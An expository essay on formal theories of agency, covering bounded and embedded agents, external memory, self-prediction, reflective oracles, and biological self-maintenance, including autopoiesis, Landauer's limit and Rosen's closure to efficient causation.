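For example, suppose an agent sends "on" and "off" equally often by default, and "on" is worth 1 and "off" is worth 0. Always sending "on" takes 1 bit. If each bit used lowers utility by 1, this leaves a net value of 0, which is worse than the 0.5 the agent gets by default. Its best policy is to send "on" two thirds of the time, which uses 0.08 bits and leaves 0.585. If each bit lowers utility by only a third, it should send "on" eight times in nine. A good default also reduces the number of bits needed. If the agent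 already sends "on" 90% of the time, always sending "on" takes only 0.15 bits.

Subtracting a penalty for thinking from utility seems to bring back the regress that troubled Russell and Subramanian, because finding the best trade-off also takes thought. Ortega and colleagues reply that the agent never calculates this trade-off. The agent works towards its original goal until something interrupts it at an unforeseen moment, and the resulting choice looks to an outside observer like a deliberate compromise between utility and effort.

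Ortega's thesis compares information cost with the amount of computation in the task of finding the largest of ten shuffled numbers, from 1 to 10, by looking at some or all of them. The largest number found averages 7.3 after two looks, 9.2 after five and 10 after all ten, so the later looks add little. As the number of looks increases, the information cost, measured in bits, rises almost exactly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

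But work is proportional to bits only for a list of fixed length. Picking out one option in a thousand takes about 10 bits, and one in a million about 20. Finding the option by random draws takes a thousand draws on average in the first case and a million in the second, so doubling the bits can multiply the work by a thousand. Ortega and colleagues point out that an agent looking for a good enough option can test many at once. This could keep the time constant, but only with a thousand times as many processors. Ortega also acknowledged knowing of no proof for the proposed link between computing a function and communicating it. The formula is therefore more useful for describing how a hurried agent stays near its defaults than for predicting how many seconds the agent needs.

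### Leaving the past where the agent can find it

An agent can also run out of memory, because its history keeps growing while its storage stays the same size. One remedy is to leave part of the record in the environment. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that another particular observation came earlier. For example, a reader who always marks her place by folding a page can infer from the fold that she once saw that page unfolded. Martin and colleagues prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation and remain just as informative about what comes next.

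The experiments used a grid of 13 × 13 squares with a hidden goal. Each square had a faint pattern of noise that distinguished it from the others. The agents had no record of earlier observations, so they had to store everything they learned about the route in adjustable numbers called weights. The simplest agents had between 16 and 576 weights for each possible action. In some runs the floor was bare, and in others it showed the shortest path to the goal.

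An agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward with the path visible than one with 64 weights per action did on the bare floor. Martin and colleagues conclude that the environment had substituted for up to 48 weights per action. Agents of this type needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal without a path, but even the smallest reached it reliably with one. Random paths and simple landmarks also helped agents of some sizes, so the agents were not just following a line to the goal.

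However, calling the shortest path the agent's memory is questionable, because the researchers drew it and it contains the solution to the task. The experiment also varied bandwidth and memory together, because the number of weights determined how much the agent could see. An agent with 16 weights saw a patch of 4 × 4 pixels, and one with 576 saw the full 24 × 24.

A further experiment comes closer to real external memory. Each agent left a trail that gradually faded, and the agent was not explicitly rewarded for making or following it. At 256 weights per action, an agent with a trail did at least as well as a larger agent without one. The evidence at 400 weights was weaker, and agents of other sizes did not pass this test, although the trail tended to raise total reward at nearly every size.

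An agent's actions can shape its later observations. If it leaves a trail in its environment, it can later read information there that it had no room to store in memory. But it can read each part of the trail only where it left it, so going back to a distant part takes time, and that part may have faded by then.

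## What changes when the agent is computed by the world it acts on?

If a robot stores part of its memory as a trail on the floor, the environment can change that part. It can also change the rest, because the robot's chips are in the same room, where heat or a technician can alter what they store. Every step of the robot's computation is also a physical process in that room. Hutter's model leaves this out, and so does bounded optimality, which limits the agent's machine but keeps it outside the environment. In both, the environment can affect the agent only through its observations.

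*Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, contrasts such dualistic agents with *embedded* ones. Its dualistic agent, Alexei, is playing a video game and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy, the embedded agent, is part of the world she is trying to change. She has no clear input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can think about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. These features are connected. For example, a world much larger than Emmy may contain an exact copy of her. Whatever she decides, the copy decides too, so it is unclear where her output ends.

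### A map that has to include itself

A complete model of Emmy's world would have to describe Emmy, including the model in her head. If she had 100 bits of memory in a world of 1,000 bits, a full record of the world's state would generally need ten times the memory she has.

A short description can determine a large world. The entire rule of the Game of Life is that a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. An agent on the grid could store this rule, and the starting pattern too if it was simple. An agent can therefore be smaller than its world and have the right model of it, as *Embedded Agency* acknowledges, but it may only be able to work out the consequences roughly. Standard theories of ideal reasoning don't cover this case, because they assume that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

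More memory and speed would not remove the problem of self-reference. An agent's predictions are part of the world it is predicting, so they can change what happens. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a rival who can read the agent's prediction of their next move can always play a different one.

These difficulties undermine the way AIXI learns, because the main guarantees about its actions assume that the true environment is on its list of hypotheses. Without that assumption, such a learner's predictions are still nearly as good as those of any program on the list. But its beliefs may oscillate forever, and its estimates of particular quantities may be arbitrarily wrong.

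But predicting one's own exchange with the world can take much less than a model of everything. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a hidden bit. One action replaces the bit with a new coin toss, and the other leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. If each reading is right nine times in ten, the odds that the bit is 1 are 9 to 1 after one reading of 1, 81 to 1 after two, and 729 to 1 after three. A model needs infinitely many levels of confidence to predict the readings after every possible run of actions.

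But the agent in the example follows a rule that never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row. It gets at most three readings of each bit, so the odds can take only seven values, from 1:729 to 729:1. A model of the agent and the environment together is therefore finite, although a full model of the environment alone is infinite.

The finite joint model covers only what this agent actually does, so nobody could use it to find out whether leaving the bit alone ten times would work better. The agent also could not store the model, because the agent has only three memory states and the model has to keep track of those as well as the odds.

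### Moving the agent into its environment

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring move the agent into its environment in stages. They start with an agent that can rewrite itself. At each step, its program produces an action and the program it will run next, within fixed limits on time and memory.

A *space-embedded* agent keeps its code and memory in the environment, which can rewrite them too. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. Suppose sparks from the furnace can flip the bit in which the thermostat stores its last command. At 6:10 the reading is 65.5°F and the last command was "on", so the thermostat should send "on" again. If a spark has just flipped the bit, it sends "off", and the room starts to cool too early. The history is the same with or without the spark, but the action differs because the spark changed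 the thermostat's memory without going through the thermometer.

The environment can then write any information straight into the agent's memory and read that memory, which replaces separate observations and actions respectively. Orseau and Ring therefore drop both from their equations. At this stage, a separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the agent's program.

For a *space-time-embedded* agent, the environment also does the computing. The agent's proposal and the environment's reply merge into one step, and the value of the agent becomes

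V(π<sub>1</sub> … π<sub>t−1</sub>) = Σ ρ(π<sub>t</sub> | π<sub>1</sub> … π<sub>t−1</sub>) [γ<sub>t</sub> u(π<sub>1</sub> … π<sub>t</sub>) + V(π<sub>1</sub> … π<sub>t</sub>)].

Here π<sub>t</sub> is the agent's whole code and memory at step *t*, and the sum runs over everything it could become. ρ gives the laws of the environment, *u* is the utility, and γ<sub>t</sub> is the weight of that step. AIXI's rule has a max at every step, where the agent picks an action, but this equation has none. The only choice is the initial program π<sub>1</sub>, which must fit within a set length. Everything afterwards follows from ρ, including how much computing the agent gets to do, so the model needs no separate time limit.

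Orseau and Ring illustrate this with an agent in the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart", and receives a reward of 1 for every step in which the heart survives. Gliders arriving from outside can destroy the heart. The best agent is the starting square whose heart survives longest on average. To survive, the agent may have to learn about the gliders and respond to them, but nothing in the square has to represent the goal.

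Once the grid runs, the agent's cells mix with their surroundings, and the heart may drift from its original square. Orseau and Ring note that π<sub>t</sub> is then only a window onto the part of the world that the utility function takes into account. Someone still has to choose a boundary, as in the reference frames of Abel and colleagues, but the boundary now has to follow a moving pattern.

Also, when the environment has access to an agent's code, no agent can do well in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code and gives it no reward, while rewarding every other agent at every step.

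Orseau and Ring concede that their equation hides the interaction loop, which makes it harder to reason about what the agent does. *Embedded Agency* objects that the model still depends on a superintelligent designer outside the universe who chooses the agent to put in it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Their doubt seems justified, because the equation would apply equally well to a rock whose designer wanted it to last.

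### How the loop reappears

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) recover the loop inside a world that computes the agent. They consider environments, such as the Game of Life, that can carry out any computation and in which each small part changes according to its immediate neighbours. Their agent is an *automaton*, a machine with a finite number of internal states. It occupies some of the environment's cells, with separate cells for its inputs, outputs and internal state.

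They prove that this automaton has an ordinary interaction loop if, over some fixed number of world steps, only the input cells can affect its internal state. It then receives observations, updates its memory and acts, and everything else is its environment, which it can only partly observe. An agent can therefore be in a closed loop with the same world that computes it.

The condition is hard to meet because influence in the Game of Life can spread by one cell per step in every direction. If the internal state fills a 10 × 10 block, 44 surrounding cells can affect it within one step, and 300 can affect it within five. If an automaton takes five world steps for each of its own, all 300 cells count as input. More cells can therefore affect a slower agent between its actions.

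This also explains how the theorem fits with Orseau and Ring's model, in which the channels disappear. Orseau and Ring drop observations because the environment can write anywhere in the agent, whereas Lewandowski and colleagues count everything that enters the agent as an observation. A glider that destroys the heart is then an input, and the wreckage is the agent's new internal state. The formal loop continues after the agent's death, just as Hutter's policy keeps picking actions after the battery has gone flat. The loop is informative about agency only if most of what reaches the internal state comes through a small part of the boundary, such as a thermometer.

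Being inside the world also limits what the automaton can perceive. It can't be arbitrarily small, so it misses the finest details. Each of its steps generally takes several steps of the world, so it also misses the fastest changes.

### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues wanted to know when an agent with limited capacity should keep learning instead of settling on a fixed policy. They propose an objective called *interactivity*:

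I = K(future) − K(future | past).

The future is the agent's next *T* inputs and outputs, and the past is all its earlier ones. K(*x*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *x*, and K(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given *y*. Interactivity is high when an agent's behaviour is complicated but its past makes it predictable. For an agent that produces one bit per step and observes only its own output, three kinds of behaviour over the next 10,000 steps compare roughly as follows:

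| Behaviour | Bits needed from scratch | Bits needed given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | A few | A few | About 0 |
| Fair coin tosses | 10,000 | 10,000 | About 0 |
| Repeating a random 1,000-bit pattern | 1,000 | A few | About 1,000 |

Lewandowski and colleagues argue that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, because a machine with few internal states can't produce behaviour that takes a long program to describe. More capacity always allows more interactivity, since the agent can use it to store more of its past and search possible futures.

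However, their proof of the upper limit assumes that the automaton produces the whole exchange, including the inputs. Suppose a loop of tape with a million random bits runs past a device that copies each bit. After one full turn, the future can be predicted perfectly from the past, but describing the next turn without using the past would still take about a million bits. The device then has an interactivity of about a million bits and almost no memory of its own, because the tape serves as its memory. So the limit holds for an agent that generates its own inputs, but not in every environment.

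Their second theorem is that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. They define an automaton as having stopped learning when its internal state no longer changes. By that definition, a music box is learning while its drum turns, so this part of the theorem mainly shows that memory is useful.

The reinforcement learning version uses learning in a more familiar sense. No program can compute K in general, so this version replaces complexity with prediction error. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour. One copy stays frozen while another keeps learning, and the agent's score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. The agent therefore seeks behaviour that it can't yet predict but can learn to predict.

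If the predictor stops learning, the two copies make the same errors and the score is zero by definition. If the policy stops changing, its behaviour becomes regular enough for the predictor to settle, and the score falls. The need to keep learning therefore comes from the objective, not from being embedded alone. A thermostat holding a room near 65°F can follow the same rule for decades. In an otherwise empty Game of Life, a 2 × 2 block of live cells never changes, so a heart of that shape would survive for ever without learning.

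Lewandowski and colleagues used the objective to test neural networks. Each action was a list of 1,000 numbers, and the policy's only input was its own previous action. They compared two kinds of policy. A *deep linear network* multiplies its input by one table of numbers after another. A *ReLU network* also replaces negative values with zero between these multiplications, which lets it compute more complicated functions.

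The linear networks sustained their interactivity and produced actions that resembled a slowly changing wave. The ReLU networks collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear networks wider raised the score slightly, and making them deeper raised it much more. The collapse of the ReLU networks is consistent with earlier evidence that nonlinear networks can lose their ability to learn when their data keep changing. But the predictor was also linear, which may have favoured policies whose actions a linear rule can predict.

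The test also used an environment that only echoed the agent's actions. Those actions determined every observation, so the agent's actual plasticity, as Abel and colleagues define it, was zero no matter how high its interactivity was.

### Predicting one's own choice

An embedded agent that models the whole world also models its own decision, which makes it harder to ask what would happen if it decided otherwise. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent searches for proofs about what each choice leads to. If it proves that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings nothing, it takes the $5.

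Suppose such a proof existed. The agent would take the $5, and the claim "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" would be true simply because it never takes the $10. So a proof of the claim would make the claim true. By Löb's theorem, if we can prove that a proof of a claim would make it true, then the claim itself is provable. An agent that searches long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

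*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) avoids such proofs by making the agent uncertain about its own actions. The agent considers many possible *universes*, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. It updates their probabilities after each observation and each of its own actions. From this mixture of universes, it predicts what it will do next and what would follow each action. Every action must keep some probability, because predicting what would follow an action with zero probability would involve dividing by zero.

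This *self-prediction* can change what the agent does. Suppose it plays a game once with another agent. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. The agent gives an 80% probability to universes where the other player runs the same program and makes the same choice, and 20% to universes where the other player chooses by tossing a coin. In both kinds of universe, the agent starts out equally likely to cooperate or defect.

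If the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with a probability of 90%, for an expected payoff of 2.7. If the agent defects, that probability is 10% and the expected payoff is 1.4, so the agent cooperates. An agent that treats its choice as separate from the world would assign a 50% probability to the other player cooperating, whichever option it chose. It would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it would defect.

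The two players' choices are correlated, but neither affects the other. If an experimenter forced one player to cooperate, the other's choice would stay the same. The correlation therefore isn't part of a closed loop. Meulemans and colleagues respond that nothing outside the world forces an embedded agent's choice, so the agent should use the evidence its choice provides. Under causal decision theory, the more orthodox view, an agent should ignore such evidence and consider only what its actions cause.

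An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can also get stuck on one choice. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent almost always takes the left path and would take the right path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects the right path to go badly, keeps left and never finds out whether it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any deterministic policy can look best to an agent with suitable starting beliefs.

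### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

A self-predicting agent's forecasts become accurate if the actual universe, with the agent in it, is among its hypotheses. The simplest way to try this is to let AIXI's mixture of programs predict the agent's actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this version, which they call joint AIXI, in a very easy environment that repeats the agent's last action. They proved that for some uncomputable sequences of actions, the mixture never learns to predict the repetition reliably, but they do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence. Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any program in its mixture, so its hypotheses are not guaranteed to include the universe that contains it.

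Adding hypotheses to an agent's list doesn't solve the problem when two such agents meet. If each adds the other's policy, its own best policy may change, and the other agent's list then lacks that new policy.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) found a solution in *Reflective Oracles*. In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "Does this machine output 1 with a probability greater than *p*?", where the machine may itself consult the oracle.

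Such a machine could be programmed to make the oracle wrong. Suppose it asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above 50%, and then does the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, since yes would make the machine output 0 and no would make it output 1. The oracle can avoid this by answering at random, with yes half of the time. The machine then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, and the definition allows either answer when the probability equals the one in the question. If the machine asked about 30% instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle answers all such questions consistently.

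An agent can use the oracle to choose an action. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. The agent can't always find this out by simulating the world, because the world may contain other agents that are simulating it in turn, and the simulations would never end. Instead it describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2,

where *u* is the utility of each action on a scale from 0 to 1. With utilities of 1 for $20 and 0.75 for $15, the probability is 0.375. The agent asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half, gets the answer no, and takes action 0.

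The same method works when the world contains other agents. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Two deterministic players can't both predict each other correctly, since one of them would always want to switch. With a reflective oracle, each plays heads half the time. This is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player gains by being the only one to change. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that the description of the world doesn't need to identify them as players.

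*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that learn about each other over time. Its set of policies includes every computable policy and also the best policies for agents that are uncertain which of these they face. The paper also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. The whole solution is *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge on the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. An agent with a deadline therefore can't know whether its current guess is good enough to act on.

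Meulemans and colleagues designed an alternative oracle that answers questions about the predictions of the agent's own mixture of universes. The agent can ask only a limited number of questions per action, so it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With either kind of oracle, all the agents must also use the same one for their predictions to be consistent. Its answers already take into account what the agents predict about each other.

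### Embedded but not bounded

In a world whose physics included a reflective oracle, an agent that used it would be an ordinary part of that world, and the world would compute it. Yet the agent would still have unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter regard as the main limitation of this approach. *Embedded Agency* counts being smaller than the environment among the marks of an embedded agent, so by that standard the oracle's users fall short. It is clearer to treat being embedded and having limited resources as two properties:

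| Agent | Does the world compute it? | Are its resources limited? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | No |
| The best program for a given machine | No | Yes |
| Space-embedded agent | No, but the world can rewrite it | Not necessarily |
| Agent with a reflective oracle | Yes, if the world contains the oracle | No |
| Finite automaton in the Game of Life | Yes | Yes |

Being embedded in the world and having limited resources cause different problems. An embedded agent has to deal with predictions that affect what they predict. Random answers can make those predictions consistent, but they don't help an agent that has run out of time or memory. A chess program on a slow computer is short of time, but it never has to predict what its opponent would do after reading its code.

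Nobody has found an oracle in real physics, so real embedded agents are bounded too. But their limits can change, whereas bounded optimality takes the machine as given. Orseau and Ring consider it an advantage of their model that an agent can improve both its policy and the device that runs it. A robot could add memory or shield a chip from sparks, and a fire in the same room could destroy the memory and the chip.

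## Must an agent keep itself in existence, and can a computer program do so?

A living cell replaces its own parts, but a robot whose chips have burned out has no loop with its surroundings until somebody replaces the chips. Many theoretical biologists treat this difference as the line between machines and agents. In their view, a loop belongs to an agent only if it helps keep that agent in existence.

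### Parts that make one another

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called a cell's ability to produce itself *autopoiesis*. Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and others later explained it in terms of *constraints*, which channel a process without being used up by it. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, give the example of an enzyme, which changes the speed of a chemical reaction and comes out of it unaltered. Enzymes don't last, so the cell has to make more, and for that it needs other enzymes and a membrane to hold the ingredients together. A system has *closure of constraints* if each of its constraints depends on others in the system and helps to produce others. Such a system is still open to its surroundings, because it needs outside energy to rebuild its constraints.

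Closure of constraints requires more than feedback, and a thermostat lacks it. A robot that drives itself to a charger comes closer, since its battery powers its motors and its motors carry the battery to the charger. But when a motor burns out, the robot cannot build a new one. *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) makes the same distinction for a Turing machine, whose head and tape can form a feedback loop without producing each other.

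According to Jaeger and colleagues, closure also gives an organism its first goal: to keep existing. A system that cannot perish or be damaged has no reason to act, and any purpose a machine has comes from someone else.

The opposing view is that a goal supplied from outside is enough for agency. Economists and statisticians usually work this way, assigning a system a quantity to maximise and asking how well it does. The target-seeking torpedo in Rosenblueth and colleagues' essay is a good test case because it can succeed only by destroying itself. It turns when the ship turns, no matter who wanted the ship sunk. A biologist can reply that the goal belongs to the navy, but that explains why the torpedo exists and who cares whether it hits, not how it steers.

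So self-maintenance doesn't seem necessary for pursuing a goal, but it does affect how long a loop can last without help. That duration depends first on energy.

### The price of a bit

An agent with limited memory has to overwrite old readings with new ones. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. In the general form that Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, give, reducing a system's entropy by *n* bits at temperature *T* releases at least

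*n* × *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2

of heat, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, or about 27°C, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

A thermostat that stored and then erased every reading and command would erase 2,016 bits a day, which by Landauer's limit takes at least 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A 10-kilowatt furnace that burns for a third of the day uses about 5 × 10²⁵ times as much. The minimum is tiny for a cell too. A molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, releases enough energy to erase about 28 bits. *E. coli* gathers roughly a hundredth of a bit per second in a shallow gradient, so at Landauer's limit one molecule would power 47 minutes of sensing. A loop that keeps overwriting its memory must therefore use some energy, but moving, heating and rebuilding are far more likely to exhaust a real agent's supply.

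Some memories waste more energy than others. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, considered a system that responds to a changing signal while in contact with a heat bath. They proved that each time the signal changes, the system loses on average

*W* = *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 × (*I*<sub>mem</sub> − *I*<sub>pred</sub>).

*I*<sub>mem</sub> is the number of bits the system's state carries about the present signal, and *I*<sub>pred</sub> is the number it carries about the next one. A system that matches its signal could use that match to do work. The loss arises when the signal changes in a way the system's state did not predict, because part of the match disappears and the system can no longer use it.

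Suppose that a molecule takes a fresh copy of a two-valued signal at every step and gets it wrong one time in ten. If both values are equally common, the loss depends on how often the signal changes:

| Chance that the signal changes | Bits about the present signal | Bits about the next signal | Useless bits | Energy lost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.211 | 0.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules |
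| 50% | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules |

The system may lose more energy as it settles after each change. Quenneville and Sivak (2018) studied simple models of this kind of system in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*. In those models, useless memory accounted for all of the loss when the signal changed extremely slowly, and for at least a certain share of it otherwise.

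A brick remembers nothing, so by this measure it wastes nothing. The result matters for systems that need some memory to function, because the least wasteful memory for them holds only what helps to predict the signal. But Still and colleagues assume that the system does not affect the signal. Their equation covers a device that tracks the weather but does not apply, without changes, to a thermostat, whose commands alter the next reading.

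### Information worth having

Kolchinsky and Wolpert define *semantic information* as the part of a system's information about its surroundings that affects whether the system continues to exist. To identify it, they scramble the system's information and compare what happens next with what would have happened otherwise.

If we swapped rocks between fields, they would not crumble any sooner. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean would be about as strong an hour later. But if we moved birds that had hidden food for the winter to unfamiliar forests, many would starve, because their memories would no longer match where the food was. The birds' memories therefore contain semantic information. There is almost none in the rocks, the hurricanes, or a block of cells in the Game of Life that survives simply because nothing disturbs it.

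Scrambling all the information shows only that some of it mattered. To find out how much, Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the smallest amount that preserves the system's chances of survival. In their worked example, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. An agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is and moves towards it, and it can eat once it is within one place of the food. If it goes too long without eating, it dies.

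The agent has log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information about the food. If we scramble all of it, the agent heads for a random place. It still eats whenever the food is in one of the three middle places, which is 60% of the time, because it can reach all three from where it starts. When the food is at one end, two of the five possible destinations bring the agent close enough. It therefore finds the food 76% of the time instead of always.

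If we scramble only the differences among the three middle places, the agent eats as reliably as before. It only needs to distinguish whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. These have probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%, so the distinction takes 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits are accurate but don't affect the agent's survival.

Such information can provide far more energy than it takes to acquire. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger containing a million joules that is in one of two places, when there is time to visit only one. Knowing which place to visit takes one bit of information, which requires at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules to acquire, while guessing loses half a million joules on average. Information can also do harm, as it would for a mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it.

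This measure can distinguish the two sides of a loop, which two-way influence cannot. A bacterium dies sooner if we scramble what it senses, but the surrounding liquid does not depend on the bacterium in a comparable way. If we scrambled a thermostat's readings, the thermostat would last about as long as before, but the pipes in the house might freeze and burst. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a similar case, an artificial pancreas that keeps a patient alive by measuring the patient's blood sugar and delivering insulin.

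The measure depends on the observer's choices. One is the timescale, since a bird's memory of its food stores is worth nothing over one minute but may be vital over a winter. Another is the standard of existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use low entropy, because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium. By that standard, a person who turned into a rhinoceros would have lost nothing. They concede that the scientist sets this standard from outside, just as an economist sets a utility function. They defend it on the grounds that it applies to any physical system and that almost any long-term goal requires the agent to survive for a while. The second point is a good reason to expect agents with long-term goals to look after themselves, but it makes survival a means to those goals, so it doesn't support the claim that every agent must have survival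 as a goal in itself.

### Does every agent run out of surprises?

The proposal that places an agent's boundary at the narrowest cut in its loop also includes an argument that no agent can last forever. An agent has a finite number of states, while its environment may be unlimited, so the environment will eventually learn everything the agent can do. The agent's actions will then carry no surprise, so no information will flow and the loop will stop.

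A small closed world shows where this goes wrong. If an agent and its environment have *N* joint states and follow fixed rules, some state must occur twice within *N* steps. The same state always has the same successor, so everything repeats from then on. The thermostat and its room have 128 joint states of temperature and last command, so at five minutes a step they must repeat within 10 hours and 40 minutes. They do so after 45 minutes, and from then on anyone with the record can predict every reading and command. The loop is still unbroken, because the readings still determine the commands. If someone holds a match under the thermometer, the next command may change.

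An unlimited environment need not repeat. Suppose it sends the agent the binary digits of 1, 2, 3 and so on, but reverses a digit whenever the agent's last action was a 1. The agent copies each digit it receives as its next action. Its observations determine its actions, and its actions affect its later observations. Neither sequence ever settles into a cycle, even though the agent needs only one bit of memory.

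A finite number of states doesn't limit surprise either. A fair coin has two states, and each toss produces a new bit of information even for someone who knows its probabilities exactly. The argument also assumes that the environment learns, but some environments, such as a house, don't learn.

Real agents do stop existing, but flat batteries, worn parts and fires explain this without reference to what the environment has learned. The argument would not apply to an agent that could keep finding energy and replacing its parts, so the question is again whether a program could do this.

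### Programs that write programs

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen thought organisms differ from every machine because they are *closed to efficient causation*, meaning that whatever does the making inside an organism is also made inside it. Organisms uncontroversially make their own catalysts, as Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) point out in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*. Rosen also claimed that no computer can simulate such a system, and this is controversial.

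In Rosen's model, a metabolism *f* turns food *A* into products *B*, and a repair process Φ uses those products to make more of *f*. Something must then make Φ, and something else must make that. Rosen avoided an endless series of makers by letting the products themselves do the job:

*B* = *f*(*A*)

*f* = Φ(*B*)

Φ = *B*(*f*).

Rosen argued that a computer trying to unroll this circle would never finish. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) replied in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* by solving the equations in the lambda calculus, a mathematical language in which the same expression can be a function, an input or a result. Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives an equation for *f* alone, and a standard operation of the calculus produces an expression that satisfies it. In a computer, this becomes a program that writes a second program, which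 writes a third, which writes the first again, a kind of circle that programmers routinely use.

Much of the remaining dispute is about whether a computation must finish. *Closing the Loop* (2024) observes that Rosen's best-known book never uses "computable". Rosen wrote "simulable" instead, and required the machine to halt with an answer after a finite number of steps. *Genealogies of organizational closure* defends Rosen on this basis, arguing that Mossio and colleagues' solution fails if every computation has to finish. *Rosen’s (M,R) system in process algebra*, which presents a simulation of the model, replies that the usual definition of computability does not require a program to finish on every input.

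The reply seems right for anything that runs in a loop. A thermostat's program never finishes, yet a computer can run it. Each command has to arrive in finite time, but the sequence of commands does not have to end. Requiring a program to halt makes sense when it is calculating an answer, but not when it is modelling an organism, which succeeds by continuing to function.

Rosen's defenders also argue that the parts of an organism are *impredicative*, meaning that each is defined by reference to a whole to which it already belongs. Mossio and colleagues answer that Rosen's equations are circular without being impredicative, and that some impredicative systems are computable anyway. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects to a different premise, that we can model living things without regard to time or to what they are made of.

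Mossio and colleagues do concede to Rosen that no Turing machine builds its own reading head, so in a computer a set of programs closes the circle while the machine that runs them stays outside it. The same is true of artificial life in software. In *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, Stepney (2025) writes that Varela and Maturana's original account of autopoiesis included a computational model, and that later programs can regrow damaged images. But no virtual system yet combines self-production, agency and open-ended adaptation, and most ignore thermodynamics or include only a crude substitute for energy.

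Whether a program can maintain itself depends on where we draw its boundary. A pattern in a simulated world can repair damage that the world does to it. If the agent includes the chips it runs on, it also has to obtain electricity and spare parts, and today people do that for it. A computer that ran its own power station and chip factory might count as maintaining itself.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that adding mechanisms cannot make a system closed, because a system is either closed or not. But a system can still gain an all-or-nothing property through a series of steps. For example, people can join hands one at a time to form a line, which becomes a ring only when the last person takes the first person's hand.

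### Deciding what matters

Jaeger and colleagues argue separately that agency is not computation, starting from the claim that a system must work out what matters before it can follow any rule. They call this *relevance realization* and attribute it to all organisms, including bacteria. A thermostat's designer has already decided that temperature matters and the smell of gas does not, but a person in the same room has to work out what matters, possibly in a situation they have never met before.

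Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can pick out which features of a situation are relevant. An algorithm could search for the relevant features only if it had a list of candidates, but choosing that list is another problem of relevance, which needs a list of its own. No one can write a complete list in advance either, because the features that matter in different situations have nothing in common, and organisms keep creating new possibilities by acting. Since organisms do pick out what is relevant, they conclude that no program can capture organisms' behaviour completely.

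The regress is a problem for organisms too, so something must stop it. Jaeger and colleagues answer that a bacterium inherits its responses, which are habits that evolution shaped over many generations. But if an inherited starting point can stop the regress in a bacterium, it is hard to see why one from training or artificial selection couldn't stop it in a program. They would reply that people still chose the program's target. That is the earlier disagreement about where goals come from, and it doesn't affect whether the process is a computation.

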